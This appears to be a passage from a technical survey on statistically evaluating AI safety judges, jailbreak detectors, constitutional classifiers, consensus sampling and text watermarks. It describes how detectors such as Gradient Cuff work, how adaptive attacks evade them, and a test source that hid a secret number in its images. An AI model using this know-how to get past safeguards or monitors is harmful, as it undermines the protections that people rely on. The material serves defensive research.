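When harm is rare, a small error in the judge's estimated specificity can greatly change the corrected share. The same reported 4.7% would correspond to a true share of 0.9% if the specificity were really 96%, and 3.1% if it were 98%. The corrected estimate can also be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an AI judge that was right on 91 of 94 negative examples, and sets the estimate to zero whenever the reported share is below 3.2%. A zero obtained this way is weak evidence that the true share is zero.

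Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty in a confidence interval. If the judge labels n responses and people have checked it on m₀ safe and m₁ harmful ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ²·s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the first term. In simulations with 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of θ. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

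A valid interval may still be too wide to be useful. In the 2% example, suppose people check the judge on 500 safe and 500 harmful responses, and the judge then labels an unlimited number. The formula gives an estimate of 2% plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. If people had instead labelled 1,000 random responses without the judge, the margin would have been 0.9 points. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected judge beats human labels alone. The condition is easiest to meet when θ is near one half. At a true share of 2%, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 98.6% to meet it. None of the seven judges they tested did so on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, though one did on an easier benchmark.

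Developers can also combine the two sources through prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the traffic, and the judge labels both that sample and everything else. The estimate starts from the rate in the human labels and is adjusted for the difference between the judge's rate in the sample and its rate overall. With 1,000 human labels and the best weighting, the margin in the example falls to about 0.7 points. The sample must come from the traffic being measured, though. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version of this method is biased if the labelled sample has a different share of positive cases. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias if the judge's error rates stay the same.

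A judge's error rates may differ from one model to another. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful responses 2% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 97% on the first and 95% on the second. A developer who measures the error rates on the first and applies them to both will estimate harmful response rates of 2% and 4.3%. For example, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that an evaluator marked many single-letter answers as harmful, and only some of the fine-tuned models gave such answers.

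Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that sharing a judge's error rates across models can reverse a comparison. When two small models answered biology exam questions, the denominator s + c − 1 for one judge was 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. A shared correction confidently ranked the less accurate model first. Fiedler recommends reporting s + c − 1 separately for each model, with its uncertainty, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison. That requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the reduction in labeling that made a shared correction attractive.

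### When the policy changes

An operator who rewrites a safety policy usually pastes the new text into the judge's instructions and expects the verdicts to change accordingly. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 13 judges. Ten were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were guard models.

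The researchers' original policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It treated neutral information about most of these topics as low severity and safe, and high-severity material as unsafe. For the two main datasets, annotators recorded each prompt's topic and severity as well as the verdict, so the researchers could work out the correct labels under a changed policy without having annotators label the prompts again.

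The MultilingualPrompts dataset has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which require local knowledge to understand. NovelPrompts has 194 English prompts that refer to slang or events from after July 2024, close to the training cutoff of many of the judges. The researchers added 1,000 exchanges from Sorry-Bench, a public dataset in which a response counts as unsafe if it complies with an unsafe request. They ran each judge five times.

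The study defines context-sensitivity as the share of verdicts that change when the judge also receives a note about the prompt, such as an explanation of a slang term. It defines steerability as the share that change when the policy changes and the prompt stays the same. Both measures count right and wrong changes alike, so the researchers also measured accuracy.

The notes helped when they contained information the judges lacked. On NovelPrompts they raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, by 0.06. On MultilingualPrompts they made no consistent difference, probably because most judges could already interpret the regional terms. Notes taken from unrelated prompts had little effect. Judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts containing words that are rare on the web, which suggests that they use a note mainly when they lack information about the subject.

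The judges followed new policies much less readily. Deleting the policy left their accuracy almost unchanged, so they had evidently learned something close to the original policy in training. The researchers then tried two variants. Variant A classified all mentions of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. Variant B classified any mention of the five topics as unsafe, including a question about where to find help. On MultilingualPrompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new policies required them to change over 15%.

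Part of this shortfall may have arisen because some of the judges' many wrong verdicts under the original policy were correct under the new one and needed no change. But this cannot explain all of it, because accuracy also fell, as the table below shows.

Most of the judges could follow unusual instructions. When the policy made ball sports unsafe and everything else safe, most judges were right more than 95% of the time on 240 exchanges about sports and school subjects, though the guard models Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse. The researchers also applied the ball-sports policy to MultilingualPrompts, where every prompt counted as safe under it, even the seriously harmful ones. Most judges followed the policy, but the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15–45% of the verdicts wrong.

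The researchers then kept the same topics and rules but removed the idea of safety from the task by calling the classes 1 and 2 instead of "unsafe" and "safe". Steerability more than doubled, though it still fell short of what the policies required. The judges could evidently follow much more of the new rules when they weren't told the task was about safety.

More changes did not always mean better verdicts. These are the average balanced accuracies on MultilingualPrompts, where balanced accuracy is the mean of the TPR and the true negative rate and guessing scores 50%:

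| Policy | Text judged | Classes "safe" and "unsafe" | Classes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Prompt | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Variant A | Prompt | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Variant B | Prompt | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Original | Prompt and response | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Variant A | Prompt and response | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Variant B | Prompt and response | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Relabelling restored the lost accuracy for variant A on prompts but lowered the judges' accuracy to chance for variant B on responses. On the other two datasets, it improved accuracy in five of six comparisons. An operator would have to check that relabelling works for each policy before using it.

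The instructions asked for only a verdict, so judges that first work through the policy in writing might do better. None of the 13 models is newer than March 2026. Still, the result undermines a common use of the Rogan-Gladen correction. A judge that keeps applying its old policy has a different sensitivity and specificity under the new policy, so the operator has to remeasure both after every substantial change.

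### When annotators disagree

Measuring them again requires human labels, which the correction treats as true. Lee and colleagues state that they assume people agree, or that some agreed procedure has settled their disagreements. Disagreement is common in safety work, and how a developer should respond depends on why people disagree.

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons annotators may disagree: they misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or they hold different values. The researchers looked for each in DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated. They fitted a short list of rules (such as "unsafe if the model changes the subject after a false claim") to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

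Some raters marked conversations unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could fix this misunderstanding. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case that the policy didn't settle. Ratings also differed by age group. After a user argued that the Earth is flat, one chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A majority vote treats all these disagreements the same way, so it hides whether the minority was careless or had a principled objection.

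Asking raters the same question again after some time helps separate settled opinions from random slips, which usually don't recur. Harvey and colleagues recommend this check and cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics reported one. The check can miss misread instructions, because a rater who has misread them will probably do so again. A developer can then clarify the instructions and ask again. Any disagreement this removes came from the wording, while disagreement that remains among people who read the rule the same way is more likely to reflect their values.

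Even experts who train together can disagree about how to rate a response. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health prompts. After training together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated eight qualities using the same detailed scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. Ratings of responses about suicide were among the most divided.

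A low correlation can also arise because the responses are similar in quality, and the ratings typically lay only about half a point from their average on a five-point scale. But the disagreement over how well responses explained an AI's limits was too regular to be noise. In 163 of the 170 cases where one psychiatrist gave a response a 4, another gave it a 2. According to interviews, the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the chatbot did not claim to offer therapy and suggested seeing a therapist.

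Jafari and colleagues regard the two psychiatrists' disagreement as a conflict of values that averaging cannot resolve. A more explicit scale could specify whether the reminder is required, and both psychiatrists could then apply it consistently, even if one thought it wrong. Until someone makes that choice, the labels depend on who gives them. If a score of 2 or lower counted as a failure, the stricter psychiatrist would fail at least 92% of the responses and the other would fail almost none. A judge calibrated on one psychiatrist's labels would appear very inaccurate when tested against the other's.

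Developers sometimes try to capture differences in values by recruiting annotators from many social groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers had favoured images that divided earlier raters. Women tended to rate the pairs as more harmful to themselves than men did, as did Black raters compared with White raters. These differences were statistically significant but small. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

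Group membership therefore poorly predicts how a particular person will rate an image. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) likewise finds that agreement in DICES is low but only weakly linked to demographics. Earlier work reviewed in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that people's moral values and individual rating habits predict their safety labels better than demographics do, although this information is harder to collect. Adding members of an affected group also doesn't always make the labels stricter. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic.

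### Auditing the judge

A defender of the hypothesis-testing approach can reply that these problems were found because the judges were explicit enough to study. A moderator who removes posts by instinct also makes errors, but nobody can measure the error rates without stating what counts as an error. If a company publishes its policy and how closely its judge agreed with people in tests, an outsider can dispute a clause, rerun the judge or check a sample of labels.

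How convincing this reply is depends on what the company measures. In the 2% example, the judge agrees with the truth on 96.9% of responses, while a judge that called everything safe would agree on 98%. Agreement figures, such as the 92–95% in Mishra and colleagues' study, should therefore be reported with sensitivity and specificity. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way, so agreement doesn't show that a label measures what it should.

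The judge may also apply a different policy from the published one. A critic might persuade the company to amend a clause and then find that the verdicts hardly change. Ordinary robustness checks can miss this. Alloula and colleagues reworded their instructions without changing the meaning, and most judges' accuracy stayed the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) points out that a judge that ignores the policy would pass such a test perfectly. An auditor therefore also has to change the policy's meaning and count how many verdicts change. The auditor can do this without true labels, but needs them to decide whether the changes are correct.

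With these additions, the reply is largely right about consistency. An audit can show that a judge applies the stated policy to a stated kind of text with known error rates. It can also report those rates separately against the labels of annotators who hold different standards, instead of against a single majority label. Someone with the authority to set the policy still has to decide whether a chatbot must remind a suicidal user that it is not a professional, because an audit cannot settle that. A written policy at least lets the people affected see the decision and object to it.

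## Choosing a statistic for unsafe prompts and responses

A developer who has labels must still decide which number to compute from each prompt or exchange. They cannot compute the likelihood ratio, the best statistic in the radar example, because its numerator requires the distribution of unsafe prompts, which nobody can write down. The denominator, p0, is easier to approximate because legitimate prompts are plentiful and any language model can compute the probability of a piece of text.

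Perplexity filters use only this rough p0. They flag prompts whose wording is improbable, so they catch attacks that contain gibberish but tend to miss those written in fluent prose.

A developer can also estimate the whole likelihood ratio from examples. Suppose a classifier learns from equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts and returns the probability that a prompt is unsafe. If its probabilities are accurate, a score of 0.9 means the prompt is nine times as probable in the unsafe collection as in the safe one. Putting a threshold on the score is then an approximate likelihood ratio test, but only between those two collections, so it may do badly on an attack that resembles neither.

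The two methods that Chen presents in detail don't model the prompts at all. They measure how the protected model responds to a prompt.

### Gradient Cuff

Since a model's replies are random draws, it may refuse a malicious prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, built a statistic from this. (Chen is the same Chen who proposed the hypothesis-testing framework.) Their method submits the prompt N times and searches each reply for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". If Yᵢ is 1 when reply i is a refusal and 0 otherwise, the statistic is

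f(x) = 1 − (Y₁ + … + Y_N) / N

This is the share of replies that are not refusals, although the researchers call it the "refusal loss".

Chen's later account keeps the formula and correctly describes f as the non-refusal rate, but mistakenly defines the indicator as 1 when the prompt is a successful jailbreak. This changes which prompts the method flags. If a model refuses a malicious prompt seven times out of ten, f is 0.3 under the original definition and 0.7 under Chen's. The method flags any prompt with f below 0.5, so it catches this prompt under the original definition but misses it under Chen's. Only the original definition fits the rest of Chen's description.

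Flagging low values of f catches prompts that the model would usually refuse anyway. A good jailbreak succeeds most of the time, so its f is high, but small changes can make it fail. Before a model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Chen added random noise to the embeddings of 100 ordinary prompts and 100 jailbreak prompts from one type of attack, then plotted the average f as a "loss landscape". For ordinary prompts, f stayed close to 1. For jailbreaks, f was highest with no noise and fell quickly as the noise grew, because the model began to refuse.

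Gradient Cuff therefore has two steps. It first flags a prompt if f is below 0.5. Otherwise, it estimates the gradient of f, which measures how steeply f changes around the prompt, and flags the prompt if the size (norm) of the gradient exceeds a threshold t.

Calculus can't supply this gradient, because a reply either contains a refusal phrase or does not. The method estimates it from values of f alone, which engineers call zeroth-order estimation. It draws P random directions uᵢ, shifts every token's embedding by a small amount μuᵢ, and measures f again each time:

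g(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · [ f(x shifted by μuᵢ) − f(x) ] / μ

The researchers used N = P = 10 and μ = 0.02, which requires up to N(P + 1) = 110 replies for each prompt. An embedding has thousands of dimensions, so ten random directions are almost perpendicular, and the norm of g is roughly proportional to the square root of the summed squared changes in f. In effect, the statistic measures how much small disturbances to the prompt change the refusal rate. The measure is coarse because ten replies let f change only in steps of 0.1.

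To set t, the developer runs both steps on a collection of benign prompts and picks a value at which they flag no more than a chosen share. Hu and colleagues tested the method on two small models, with 100 harmful requests that six kinds of jailbreak had each disguised:

| Version | FPR, Llama-2 | TPR, Llama-2 | FPR, Vicuna | TPR, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 1.2% | 69.8% | 0.8% | 29.6% |
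| Both steps, FPR limit 1% | 1.2% | 79.7% | 1.0% | 53.6% |
| Both steps, FPR limit 5% | 2.2% | 88.3% | 3.4% | 74.3% |

The gradient matters most for Vicuna, which refuses fewer jailbreaks on its own. At similar false positive rates, a perplexity filter caught 73% of the jailbreaks on Llama-2 and 40% on Vicuna. The false positive rates come from only 100 benign prompts, so the 3.4% rate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

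### Token Highlighter

Generating 110 replies to screen one prompt is expensive. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, proposed a method that needs only one extra pass through the model. It exploits the fact that successful jailbreaks often make a model begin its reply by agreeing to help. The method computes an affirmation loss,

L(x) = −log P( "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." | x )

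which is low when the model is likely to begin that way. Unlike a count of refusals, this probability varies smoothly with the embeddings, so software can compute its gradient exactly. The norm of the gradient for a single token shows how strongly a small change in that token's embedding would affect the loss. The method selects the quarter of the tokens with the largest norms and multiplies their embeddings by a number β between 0 and 1. The model then answers the altered prompt. The researchers call this soft removal, since a β of zero would amount to erasing the tokens.

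Token Highlighter is not a hypothesis test, because it makes no decision. It weakens a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, including harmless ones, where it often picks words such as "How" and "Please". It therefore has no false positives to count, but it may lower the quality of answers for all users. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues combined the method with a system prompt reminding Vicuna to behave responsibly. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 cut the share of successful attacks from 36% to 1.5%. It also cut the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to a reference model's, from 65% to 33%.

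Chen tested Vicuna-7B-v1.5 against six kinds of jailbreak, with no defence and with each of seven defences, and concluded that Token Highlighter best balanced safety, quality and efficiency. Chen reused the implementations from the original experiments, in which 73% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 24% with Gradient Cuff and 14% with Token Highlighter. A method that rephrased prompts stopped more attacks, but it cut the share of preferred answers by more than half.

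This is weak evidence for the ranking. Chen co-invented both of the leading methods, and Vicuna is a 2023 model that Chen chose partly for its "mediocre safety alignment". On Llama-2, which is the same size but harder to jailbreak, every defence brought the attack success rate close to zero, so the results there could not be used to rank them. In a later test, reported in *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025), newer attacks got past Gradient Cuff 57–58% of the time on Vicuna but never on Llama-2 or Llama-3. The underlying model's own resistance to attacks seems to matter at least as much as the detector.

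Other researchers have reused Token Highlighter's gradients for different purposes. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* shows which words in a prompt had the most influence, and *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses the same calculation to find answers an attacker has planted in documents. Neither use shows that the method would protect a current model from jailbreaks.

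### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic relies on trained classifiers for its Claude models. Its developers write a "constitution", plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not help with, and use it to generate artificial training examples. The versions described here cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so H1 is much narrower than "unsafe".

An earlier version of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past it with exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the response looked harmful by itself. The new version replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with its prompt while the model is still writing.

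To reduce computation, the researchers added a linear probe. Its score is a learned weighted sum of the model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces as it processes each token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, while they estimate that a probe on a larger model needs about 377,000.

Training the probe is harder than this simple form suggests, because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges can share a harmless opening before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening. The researchers instead gave more weight to the positions where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd token could not trigger a flag.

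In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe's threshold can be low, since a false positive from the probe only adds computing time. But the larger classifier never receives an exchange that the probe does not flag, so the system's true positive rate cannot exceed the probe's.

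| System | Computing cost, relative | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 flags per million queries, comes from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries but defines it as a share of all queries. If almost all traffic is harmless, the difference is small and the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The false positive rate may be higher for scientists, since the probe flagged more of their harmless requests than the external classifiers did. The figure does not measure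 the true positive rate, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges passed.

In Anthropic's red-teaming, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that did this for all eight.

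One success in 198,000 attempts is a good result, but weak evidence that the final system is more robust than the earlier ones. At the vulnerability rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 independent attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Red-teamers' attempts are not independent, because they learn from their failures. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The evidence that the final system needs less computation is much stronger.

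### When the opponent chooses the alternative

Someone attacking a chatbot can submit a prompt, see whether the filter blocks it, and try another, so the distribution under H1 depends on the test. This is the largest departure from the textbook theory, which assumes that the distribution is fixed, as in radar, where an aircraft does not change its echo after each sweep.

With a fixed H1, the designer looks for the test with the highest TPR against one distribution, p1. With an adversary, the designer has to consider a set A of distributions from which the attacker may choose, and the goal becomes

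maximize, over tests with FPR ≤ α, the smallest TPR over all p1 in A

Statisticians call this a minimax problem because it means minimizing the largest miss rate. In the bell-curve example, an attacker who knows the test and can choose between means of 2 and −2 will pick −2 against the one-sided test, which then catches almost nothing. The two-sided test still catches 28% at an FPR of 1%, and no other test with that FPR has a higher guaranteed rate.

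The guarantee depends on what A excludes. If the attacker could also choose a mean of zero, signals would look exactly like noise, and no test could guarantee a TPR above its FPR. A harmful prompt presumably has to differ from a harmless one, but nobody has described the set of possible jailbreaks precisely enough to solve the minimax problem. Chen describes the contest with the adversary as a two-player game, but the comparison on Vicuna uses a fixed list of attacks.

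Results on a fixed list can be badly misleading. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B without added defence. Fixed attacks succeeded 12% of the time, but an attacker that learned from the model's responses succeeded 94% of the time.

Detectors have the same weakness. When Hu and colleagues adapted three attacks to Gradient Cuff, its TPR against one of them on Vicuna fell from 69% to 36%, though the other two gained little. Adapting attacks to Token Highlighter raised their success rate by at most 10 percentage points. Each defence's inventors also designed the attacks against it, and outsiders may try harder. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks on twelve published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. It adds that a detector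 with a 10% better score on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder to evade.

Attackers can also evade detectors that read a model's activations, although Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than outputs. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), an attack designed for one such detector, HiddenDetect, reduced its TPR to nearly zero on Llama-2 and Vicuna. That attack used information from inside the model, which Anthropic's users do not have.

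Some defences do better. After two kinds of additional safety training, the adaptive attacker succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B only 1% of the time, even when retrained against each defence. This is encouraging, but it concerns one attacker. A successful attack proves that the worst-case TPR is no higher than the TPR under that attack, but when an attack fails, others that nobody has tried could still succeed. The same is true of Anthropic's red-teaming.

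A filter can therefore have a low average error rate and still allow a large expected loss. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a lower bound on this loss. If an attacker accounts for a share α of all uses, succeeds with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. Suppose one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time. The filter misses only five attacks per million uses, but if each causes $100 million of damage, the expected loss is $500 per use. The paper recommends that policies state a tolerated error rate together with the expected pattern of use and the kind of adversary.

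### What no filter can detect

Some limits would remain even with unlimited examples. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter that never errs exists only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. Given that filter, one could classify any text by running the model on every prompt with every random seed until it produces that text, then applying the filter. This procedure always finishes, so it is the required algorithm. For some policies, such as a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action, no such algorithm can exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. *LLM Censorship* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about policies on what a text means, and noted that several permitted outputs can be combined into a forbidden one.

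Hypothesis testing remains possible despite these theorems, because a test with stated error rates need not be perfect. The theorems set no minimum on the average error and do not apply to outputs of limited length. Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action of a running program and can stop the program.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma does not account for the time needed to compute the likelihood ratio. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models, certain harmful prompts are indistinguishable from innocent ones to any filter that runs much faster than the model. On those prompts, any such filter has a TPR almost equal to its FPR. A slower filter could separate them, so the likelihood ratio would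 work, but it takes too long to compute.

Ball and colleagues also prove that, in some settings, no efficient filter can recognize harmful outputs. They conclude that external filters cannot be enough to make a model safe. But the theorems only show that there can be models for which such filters fail, and the researchers concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. The theorems also don't cover a probe that reads the activations of the model it protects, so they leave open whether such a probe would work.

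### Consensus sampling

If inspecting an output cannot always reveal what is wrong with it, another approach is to compare the models that might have produced it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that a developer has k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and asks every model for the probability of that output. It accepts the output with probability

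(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it rejects the output, it tries again, and after R rejections it returns nothing.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three give an output probabilities of 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011, the algorithm accepts it 95% of the time. If one model gives it a probability of 0.5 and the other two each give it 0.00001, the algorithm accepts it about 0.006% of the time. The algorithm therefore rarely accepts an output that only one model would plausibly produce, whatever the output contains.

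Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, where R is the number of rounds. This holds for every possible definition of "unsafe", so the developer needs neither a judge function nor a description of H1. However, the algorithm sometimes returns no output. If the two safe models' distributions overlap by 20%, the probability of this is at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing a probability below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the bound on the risk to 44 times the safe models' average.

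The test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a secret number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and with R = 4 it never abstained. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Independently built language models can phrase the same content in so many ways that they may overlap very little on long answers, and the algorithm would then almost always abstain.

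Kalai and colleagues point out that it also protects less well against jailbreaks than against a hidden fault in one model, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

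## Testing for a watermark: the case that fits best

A developer who watermarks a model's output deliberately creates the difference that the detector looks for and keeps the key to it, whereas a detector of unsafe prompts depends on whatever differences already exist between harmful and harmless text. As *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) points out, watermarking allows provable guarantees on both kinds of error, and detection can stay stable as models get better at imitating people. Of the six problems in Chen's table, watermark detection is closest to the radar example. The tester can work out the statistic's distribution under H0 without a model of human writing.

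### The green-list test

A widely studied text watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes how a model picks each token. Software feeds the last few tokens and a secret key into a hash function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. This output splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software adds a bonus δ to the green tokens' logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) and then draws the next token as usual. The same token may be green in one place and red in another, because the lists depend on the preceding tokens.

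To test a text, the key holder recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. The tester needs neither the model nor the prompt. A writer without the key cannot favour green tokens, so each of the n tokens is green with probability γ, like the toss of a weighted coin. The count then has mean γn and variance nγ(1 − γ). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the test statistic:

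z = (green count − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

In a long text without the watermark, z is approximately standard normal, so a threshold of 2.33 again gives an FPR of 1%.

Suppose that γ is 0.5 and 130 of 200 tokens are green. The expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or 7.07, so z is 30/7.07 = 4.24. About one in 90,000 texts without the watermark would score this high. If 13 of 20 tokens are green, the share is still 65%, but z is only 1.34. About 13% of 20-token texts without the watermark would have at least that many green tokens, so the result is weak evidence of a watermark.

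"Not watermarked" is a composite hypothesis because it covers every human author and every unmarked model. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why the tester doesn't need to know which of them wrote the text. The randomness in the test comes from the hash function, so the probability of a green token is γ for any author. A threshold on the green count therefore has the same FPR for every author, which is what Neyman and Pearson wanted from a test of a composite H0. A watermark's designer can create such a test, but nobody has found one for the hypothesis "this prompt is legitimate".

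The TPR depends on how far the bonus raises the chance of a green token. If this chance rises from γ to γ′, Wang and colleagues give the approximation

TPR ≈ Φ( [√n(γ′ − γ) − t√(γ(1 − γ))] / √(cγ′(1 − γ′)) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, t is the threshold on z, and c allows for dependence between tokens. With γ = 0.5, γ′ = 0.65, c = 1 and an FPR of 1%, the formula gives:

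| Tokens | TPR |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 50 | 41% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 200 | 98% |

These rates apply to a single test of a finished text. Someone who rechecks a text as it grows needs a different procedure to keep the FPR at 1%.

A larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but moves the model's token probabilities further from their original values. Wang and colleagues measure this distortion by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a token's probability with the watermark and without it. Their approximation is δγ′ − ln(1 + γ(e^δ − 1)) per token. A developer can set a limit on the distortion and calculate once, before the model writes anything, which γ and δ give the highest TPR. *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors* (2025) starts from the two error rates and derives the smallest distortion that can achieve them.

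In tests on three small models, GPT-2, OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, the calibrated settings detected more watermarks than earlier rules did at the same distortion. The texts were only 50 tokens long, and the FPR was 5%, which would be too high for a school that checks every essay. The theory assumes that green tokens hold about a share γ of the probability at every step. To support this, the researchers report that predicted and observed green rates lie close to a straight line (R² of at least 0.98). But they fitted the line's slope to the data, so a good fit shows only that the two rates are proportional, not that they are equal.

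### The Gumbel-max watermark

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a watermark that does not favour any list of words. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to generate a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the largest log(U)/P, where P is the probability that the model gives that token.

Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, and the key produces U = 0.6 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". The values are −0.73 and −0.35, so the software writes "dog". Averaged over all possible keys, it would write "cat" exactly 70% of the time. Statisticians call such a watermark unbiased. With any one key, the choices still follow a pattern, which makes the watermark detectable.

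The tester looks up the U of each token that appears in the text. These numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the text has no watermark, but tend to be close to 1 if it has one, because a token with a large U is more likely to be chosen.

Many rules could detect this shift. Aaronson suggested adding up −log(1 − U) over the text and flagging the text if the total is large, but he had no proof that this was the best rule. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2025) developed a method for finding better rules.

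If the tester knew every next-token probability, the Neyman-Pearson lemma would give the most powerful test. The tester could use the key to replay the model's choices, and a single mismatch would rule out an unedited watermarked text. But those probabilities depend on the prompt, which the tester rarely has, so H1 is composite and its unknown distribution changes from token to token.

Li and colleagues therefore reduce each token to a pivotal statistic, a number whose distribution under H0 is known whatever the next-token probabilities are. For Gumbel-max, this is the U of the token that appears. The test applies a score function to each pivotal statistic and adds the results. Reducing tokens this way discards some information, but it lets the tester calculate the threshold for any desired FPR from the known distribution.

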